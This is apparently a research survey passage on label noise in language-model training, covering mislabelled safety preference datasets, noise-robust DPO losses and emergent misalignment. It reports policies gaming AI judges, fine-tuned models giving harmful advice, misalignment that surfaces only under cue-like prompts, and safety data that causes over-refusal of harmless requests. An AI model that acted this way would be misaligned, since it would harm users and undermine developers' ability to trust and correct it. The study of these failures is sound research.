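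*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames test contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues themselves found that on AIME 2025, an exam written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers.

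Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, where the outcome depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

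Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but their dispute weakens other evidence that RLVR tolerates wrong labels. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If such a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, a small drop in performance from noisy labels is weak evidence of how well it learned from them. A convincing test needs a random-reward comparison, a recent benchmark and more than one model family.

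### Rewards without an answer key

An error in a preference or safety reward matters only if the policy writes responses that trigger it, a central finding that can be checked mathematically. For example, a reward model that overrates disclosing private addresses does little harm while the policy always refuses to disclose them.

The protection that inactive labels provide mostly disappears when a reward model replaces the answer key. A wrong answer in a key often matches nothing the policy writes, but a reward model scores every response, so the policy nearly always has some difference in scores to learn from. GRPO can even magnify meaningless differences. Suppose the policy writes four equally good refusals to the address request, and the reward model scores them 1.98, 1.99, 2.01 and 2.02. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages between −1.26 and +1.26, while two right and two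 wrong maths answers would get only +1 and −1. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, avoids this magnification.

Relabelling by majority answer also doesn't transfer directly to preference and safety data. It relies on correct answers matching, as they do when solutions to an equation end in the same number, but two good replies to a distressed user may have few words in common. Yes-or-no safety judgements do have a majority answer, but it may only reflect the policy's existing bias. The policy is also less likely to go through an early phase of correct learning when the errors follow a simple pattern, such as a length bias.

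Policies exploit errors in AI judges. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge gave credit for phrases that merely introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, experimenters planted eight biases in judges, and policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Real errors may be harder to notice, as when users rewarded praise before the GPT-4o update.

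A better judge can't fix a rubric that defines quality badly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, but judges who compared responses without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. Developers doing preference and safety training therefore need to check the policy's current highest-scoring responses with people or judges that don't use the training rubric.

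## Unsafe examples marked as acceptable

In SFT and DPO, the dataset supplies the responses, so a model can learn to produce unsafe text that it would rarely have written on its own. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can only reinforce responses that the policy writes itself. Some unsafe text gets into the data because annotators make mistakes or rate harm inconsistently. Much more gets in because developers later treat labels as answers to a question that the annotators weren't asked.

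### The safer of two unsafe responses

PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, records which of two responses to a prompt is safer. Developers often use the safer response as the chosen one in DPO, but it can still be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini classify every response as safe or unsafe to find out how often this happens. They did the same for the single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF and kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

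| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF (single-turn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

The judge probably missed some unsafe responses. In a check on 200 responses from the study's models, its labels matched human labels 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 mismatches it labeled an unsafe response safe.

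Very few pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF seem to be in the wrong order, although Kumar and colleagues describe its safety labels as effectively inverted. By their counts, the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one safe in only about 0.3% of pairs. Both responses are unsafe in another 82%.

In HH-RLHF, by contrast, both responses are safe in about 85% of the pairs, probably because most of the dataset compares responses for helpfulness. In one pair, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected response politely refuses, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" Neither response discloses the address, but a model trained on the pair learns to favour going along with the request.

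A preference pair can correctly rank two unsafe responses without teaching a model that both are unacceptable. A reward model can fit the pair equally well with scores of 3 and 1 or of −3 and −5, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. It will rank a refusal above both responses only if it generalises from other pairs or from the difference in severity. In DPO, similarly, doubling the probability of the chosen response lowers the loss exactly as much as halving the probability of the rejected one, even though the first change makes unsafe text more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO does the most direct damage, because it trains the model to imitate them regardless of the alternative.

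*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that it also contains the missing information, a tag marking each response as harmful or harmless. A developer can use these tags to train a cost model that scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, which isn't possible with comparisons alone. *Suan* (2026) builds its DPO pairs from the tags, but *DOG-DPO* (2026) still uses the field that records which response is safer.

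The harm from training on the unfiltered pairs is less certain, because Kumar and colleagues didn't train a model on them. Their main result, a 13.6-point drop in harmful responses, came from presenting the filtered pairs in order of difficulty, not from the filtering. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports results for models trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as the chosen one. On a set of harmful requests, 78.3% of Llama-3-8B's responses were safe, but only 45.2% of Mistral-7B's. Training on the same dataset with the paper's own method raised these figures to 87.3% and 82.1%, so unsafe chosen responses can't fully explain the low scores.

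Kumar and colleagues also built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails by matching responses tagged safe with responses tagged unsafe. After DPO on this data, their Llama model gave harmful responses to 72% of test prompts, compared with 22% after DPO on the much smaller filtered dataset. They suspect the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. But the two datasets contain different prompts, and BeaverTails has about ten pairs per prompt, so label errors may explain only part of the gap.

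### What annotators chose as harmless

The harmless part of HH-RLHF comes from red-teaming, in which crowd workers try to make a model say something harmful. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm and asked only which of two responses was more harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations with the chosen response and sorted them into three groups:

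- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it failed to give a useful answer. For example, it wrote nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information.
- In 43.7%, the chosen response was harmful, and annotators had picked it because the alternative was worse.

Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. The 43.7% applies only to the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which makes up about 27% of the dataset, so it amounts to about 12% of the whole. This is closer to the 6.6% of chosen responses that Kumar and colleagues' judge found unsafe. The judge's tendency to miss unsafe responses, its narrower definition of harm and the restriction to single-turn conversations could explain the remaining difference.

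The useless answers can also do harm. Annotators are right to prefer a confused reply to a harmful one, but a model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to give confused replies. After Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the full dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question.

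### Harmless requests treated as harmful

The opposite error is to mark a harmless request as harmful. Because the crowd workers decided for themselves what counted as harm, the red-teaming prompts include harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward and what to write with alphabet soup. If the chosen response refuses or evades such a question, the model learns to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

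A model can also learn over-refusal from data whose labels are all correct. In HH-RLHF, the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part, and "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. Suppose a word is ten times as likely to appear in a red-teaming conversation as in a helpful one. Red-teaming conversations make up 27% of the data, so they would make up about 79% of the conversations containing the word, and the model could lower its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of danger.

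Chehbouni and colleagues tested this with three older models that had little or no previous safety training. They trained each model with SFT and DPO on the helpful part, the full dataset, and the full dataset without prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

| Refusals of safe / unsafe prompts | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-2.8B | OPT-2.7B |
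| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful part only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three. Only OPT got better at distinguishing safe from unsafe prompts, and the gap between its two refusal rates widened by just 1.3 points.

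The effect on particular groups was clearer. Chehbouni and colleagues substituted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Training without identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. The test counts any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some of these refusals were probably the confused apologies the model had also learned.

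Safety training doesn't have to cause this much over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues' models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after DPO on filtered pairs. Those models were newer and about three to ten times as large, though, so the cleaner data may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on bad examples can produce behaviour that the data never contained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

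They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, where the prompts and the harmful content both come from outside the training domain and a loss of capability does not explain the change. The last condition matters because a damaged model can produce garbled text that a judge mistakes for misalignment.

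The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in a single field became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

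To find the cause, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

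Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Becoming more like such a character makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, which is an easy way to lower the training loss. But the same character would also give bad advice about money, politics and marriage, so the model starts giving bad answers far outside the field the training examples came from.

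Even harmless training examples can cause some emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) observed this after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. In both fields, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% wrong answers, when the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

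Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and dataset size and varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. They conclude that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety, but elsewhere they call the effect of 10 to 25% insignificant. Their figures support the second statement. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to questions outside the field it was trained on.

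| Wrong answers in the training data | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

The evidence for damage within the field is also weak when 10% of the training answers are flawed. With that share of flawed code, 3% of the model's coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. In finance, the share of answers rated excellent fell from 89% to 16%, but it was still 17% when half the training answers were obviously wrong. If wrong answers had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. Fine-tuning itself may have lowered the ratings by changing the style of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't fine-tune a model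 on entirely correct data. Serious harm appeared at higher shares, with 10% of finance answers dangerous when half the training answers were obviously wrong and 51% when three quarters were.

The two studies can't be compared on health, where Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the lowest threshold, because Ouyang and colleagues published the same safety figures for health as for finance, presumably by mistake. On code, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment at 75%, while Ouyang and colleagues found none even at 90%. Part of the reason may be that Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely answer every time. A model that would otherwise give a harmful answer once in 50 attempts would usually give none on such a test. The studies also used different judges, and Wang and colleagues checked samples of the misaligned answers by hand.

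The amount of training affects the threshold too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned. A much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment in GPT-4o and preserved 97.7% of its performance on the task. Whether a dataset is harmful could therefore depend on the training setup.

The number of wrong answers is also a poor measure of their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to misalignment and found large differences. Largely the same examples were harmful across models, but the most influential ones varied with model family and size. So no fixed percentage of wrong data is safe for every dataset and model.

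### Deliberate errors and ordinary mistakes

In nearly all these experiments, researchers instructed a model to write the wrong answers. The errors in each dataset belong to one field and could all come from one speaker who wants to mislead. But annotators' errors have many unrelated causes, so no single kind of speaker would explain them.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with human-written text. Their bad datasets contained 6,000 insecure functions from public code, 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and 1,876 questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent. Among versions that were still coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

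Two further results suggest that this was not ordinary emergent misalignment. Bad human data caused only slightly more misalignment than good human data, though not consistently, and it barely activated the toxic persona feature. Lightly rewording four of the datasets with GPT-4o made the models trained on them more coherent and less misaligned. The misalignment probably came from training the model on text it would not have written itself, rather than from the mistakes in that text.

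This is good evidence that scattered human errors rarely make a safety-trained model malicious, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious data could. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was less robust. It already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly of a few kinds, and fine-tuning on harmless human data raised that rate up to threefold.

The unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF fall between these cases. Nobody wrote them to mislead a model, but they are much more uniform than scattered mistakes, since most are unsafe replies to harmful requests. None of these studies tested whether training a model to imitate them causes emergent misalignment.

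### Retraining, dilution and inoculation

On standard tests, emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and fine-tuned it again on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reduced the broad misalignment more effectively than the insecure coding.

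A developer who can't identify the bad examples can dilute them by adding good ones. In the experiments with mixed datasets, misalignment disappeared on standard tests when the share of wrong answers was low enough.

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers in the training data but changes the prompts. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 still learned to write in capitals but answered new questions in English.

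The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant," used to prevent emergent misalignment, greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks, and unpopular tastes.

The SFT loss may explain why this works. Training pushes up a token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the token. If a harmful answer's next token has a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99. If the instruction to act as an evil assistant raises the probability to 0.8, the strength falls to 0.2, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

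The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't prevent misalignment. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate invented names with certain traits, such as "Alice" with capital letters. An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

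Inoculated models still learn the behavior in the wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun to use it in training Claude.

### Misbehaviour that returns in related contexts

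Dubiński and colleagues found that all three remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked each model eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

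With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. Misalignment on the maritime questions increased with the share of poisonous recipes. According to the paper's main text, ordinary questions never produced misaligned answers, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them even with 10% poisonous recipes.

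These percentages understate how consistent the bad examples were. Every fish recipe in the training data was poisonous, so the noise rate among fish recipes was 100%, and the safe recipes for other dishes didn't contradict the pattern. Diluting the data with safe fish recipes might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include any.

The same thing happened with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues either mixed it with ordinary helpful chat or retrained a misaligned model on such chat. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They also tested data that Betley and colleagues had thought harmless, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The cue there was a note that the answer was for a class.

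| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

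Diluting the insecure code with chat examples mostly hid the misalignment. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4%. Wang and colleagues, however, found mild misalignment at 75% insecure code when the rest of the data was secure code. Chat examples may make it easier for a model to limit its bad behaviour to coding contexts, which would be another reason thresholds differ between studies.

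Retraining did much better, with a rate of only 0.41% even with the cue present. But it may work less well outside chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiments, safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

After inoculation, the cues were harder to predict. GPT-4.1, inoculated while training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," but the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The inoculated models nearly always said they were Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Models trained without inoculation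 said so 31% of the time when the instruction was absent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes also made the inoculated models say they were Hitler.

These results come from SFT, mostly on text written by another model, which is a hard test for inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they repeated that instruction in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each false answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

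Anthropic's models write their own responses, including their reasoning, during reinforcement learning, which may partly explain the company's better results. But Anthropic did not include the training instruction in its tests, so its figure of 75 to 90% doesn't cover misalignment that the instruction would trigger.

A developer who suspects a particular batch of examples can check for hidden misalignment by asking the model general questions in that batch's format and on its subject. A developer who doesn't know which examples are bad won't know which formats and subjects to try. The toxic persona feature might help in that case, since it became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, but Wang and colleagues discovered it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

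## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still choose a training loss that limits the harm they do. Most of these losses are versions of DPO, but nearly all of them also work for reward models, because both kinds of training depend on a preference pair only through its reward margin, m. If L(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary loss on a pair, reversing the label gives L(−m), and the two differ by exactly the margin:

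L(−m) = L(m) + m

### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces each hard label with a soft one. It treats the recorded order as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m) = L(m) + εm

The added term penalises large margins. The loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.2 the target margin is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. Training reduces any margin above the target. Plain DPO keeps raising the margin of every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

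cDPO therefore discourages memorisation, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. In the earlier example, 20% random flips shrank the learned margin from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO softens labels that the flips have already weakened, so it learns a margin of only 0.59.

### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

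At ε = 0.2, the recorded order has a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and the reverse order a weight of −0.2/0.6 = −0.33.

This correction is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. To prove it, let m be the margin in favour of the response that the clean label prefers. The formula applies as written with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε a flip makes m and −m trade places. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε for now, the average is:

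(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m)] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m) = (1 − 2ε) L(m)

The L(−m) terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(m). For example, with m = 2 and ε = 0.2, a correct label gives a loss of −0.54 and a reversed one gives 2.79. Their weighted average is 0.13, the same as the clean loss.

The negative value reflects a weakness of the rDPO loss, which has no lower bound on a single pair. By the identity above, the loss equals L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). L(m) can't fall below zero, but the second term falls without limit as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2, it lowers the loss by 1/3 for each unit of margin, so the loss is about −10 at a margin of 30. If a model must treat many similar pairs alike, the reversed labels among them stop the loss from falling without limit, because at large margins each one raises the loss four times as much as a correct label lowers it. But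 most pairs occur only once in a dataset, and a model that can fit them separately can keep lowering its loss by raising every margin, including those of mislabelled pairs.

The correction also adds variance. At ε = 0.2, flips make the loss on a pair vary with a standard deviation of two thirds of the pair's margin. The correction doesn't recover the information lost to flips either. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in the simple calculation for random flips.

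In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which had reversed labels. DPO scored 0.99 when trained on clean labels. With the reversed labels included, rDPO also scored 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. When they instead trained reward models and then used reinforcement learning, the corrected loss scored 0.94, the softened loss 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. The task was easy because they had dropped pairs whose true scores were close.

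### Losses that discount badly misranked pairs

Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and rDPO gives them even more. Another family of losses gives these pairs less weight than other pairs, on the assumption that many of them are mislabelled.

A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant, K. An example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), which always lies between 0 and 1. Under random flips its average is:

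(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

With a symmetric loss, flipped labels only rescale the loss and add a constant. This doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. But a symmetric loss discards information about how much better one response is than the other. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that learning the right order is enough to improve on the reference model, which is a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy.

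The result also extends to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's. In this example, the theorem requires that fewer than half the labels be wrong among the pairs where GPT-4's answer is better, and likewise among the pairs where GPT-3's is better. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an annotator who always chooses GPT-4's answer, because that annotator mislabels every pair where GPT-3's is better.

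Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), weights each pair in a batch in proportion to σ(m)^(1/β′). This emphasises pairs with a low loss, whereas distributionally robust methods usually emphasise pairs with a high loss to prepare for the worst plausible dataset. When β′ is 1, the loss is −log of the average σ(m), which has its minimum in the same place as the average sigmoid loss, so minimising it is equivalent to minimising a symmetric loss. *ROPO* (2024) reduces weights in a similar way and also repeatedly filters out suspicious pairs.

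Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a bounded loss for reward models (URM) and a matching one for DPO (UDPO). Both have the form:

loss = −log [(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

At ε = 0.2, a is 0.25, and no pair can have a loss above log 4. Apart from a constant, the loss is −log of the probability that a model with margin m assigns to the recorded label, after accounting for random flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean loss. But with the right ε and unlimited data, its minimum is at the clean margin, so the two papers use "unbiased" in different senses.

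The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin up when ε is 0.2. A negative number means training lowers the margin.

| Current margin | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
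| UDPO | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

### Estimating the reliability of each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, estimate during training how likely each label is to be correct. For an annotator whose labels are right with probability η, the estimate for one pair is:

w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)]

Each training step computes w for the pairs in a batch, updates the policy with the loss w · L(m) + (1 − w) · L(−m), and moves each annotator's η towards the average w of that annotator's labels. If η is 0.8, a pair with a margin of zero gets a w of 0.8, and a pair with a margin of −4 gets 0.07.

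Cao and colleagues say that a low w turns the update towards the opposite preference. But in the DPO version, the net push is w − σ(m), and w is always larger than σ(m) while η is above 0.5, so the push fades but never reverses. With η at 0.8, the push is identical to the one in the UDPO row of the table, so the two methods differ mainly in whether the developer sets the noise rate or the training process estimates it.

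*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reverses some labels. Its method divides each pair's weight among three states. The clean state uses the ordinary loss, the flipped state uses the reversed loss, and the tied state penalises any large margin in either direction. The division depends on how many standard deviations the pair's margin lies above or below a running average. A margin well above average favours the clean state, one well below favours the flipped state, and one near the average gives the tied state its largest share. Training starts with plain DPO, and later corrections have little effect unless one state clearly dominates.

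A drawback of using a running average is that some pairs always fall below it, even if every label is right and the model agrees with all of them. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the flipped state received 26.5% of the total weight, and when they reversed 30%, it received 47%. Errors already in the data could explain some of the excess, though Pan and colleagues estimate those at only about 6%.

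*When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI 2026) replaces the single ε in the flip formula with a separate ε(x) for each example. Training alternates between updating the classifier that estimates ε(x) and updating the policy. In principle, this can correct systematic errors that a single noise rate misses. The earlier test on length-dependent flips showed how well this can work when the experimenters know which features matter.

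### Comparisons with added flips

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared most of these losses on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B against its SFT version, with GPT-5 as judge. The 0% columns use the original labels, which already contain errors.

| Win rate (%) | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
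| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO beat plain DPO by 12 to 27 points, while cDPO made almost no difference. But on TL;DR with the original labels, the robust losses did no better than IPO, which pulls every margin towards a fixed target and makes no allowance for flipped labels. Some of the robust losses' advantage on that data probably comes from regulating the margin better rather than from correcting errors.

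Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested reward models by using each one to choose the best of 20 responses. Averaged over the same datasets and flip rates, the win rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with either the cDPO-style or the rDPO-style loss, and 79.4% with URM. For Qwen-3-1.7B, it was 63.9% with the ordinary loss, 65.0% with the cDPO-style loss, 65.9% with the rDPO-style loss, and 70.1% with URM.

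Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, ran a similar comparison with Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO trained on the same flipped data, with ties allowed. Their method, PACMR-DPO, uses a small network to weight each pair. They train this network so that the policy's preference between two responses stays the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

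| Wins / losses against plain DPO (%) | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cDPO | 14 / 36 | 11 / 26 | 19 / 39 | 13 / 22 |
| IPO | 10 / 52 | 11 / 24 | 18 / 52 | 12 / 23 |
| rDPO | 45 / 13 | 52 / 11 | 45 / 19 | 41 / 19 |
| Dr. DPO | 55 / 11 | 50 / 13 | 61 / 20 | 40 / 16 |
| PACMR-DPO | 62 / 14 | 61 / 12 | 65 / 20 | 41 / 17 |

Both studies find that rDPO and Dr. DPO help against random label flips, and neither finds much benefit from cDPO. They disagree about IPO, which clearly beat plain DPO in one study and clearly lost to it in the other on much the same tasks. Differences in model, training setup and tuning can therefore matter more than the choice of loss.

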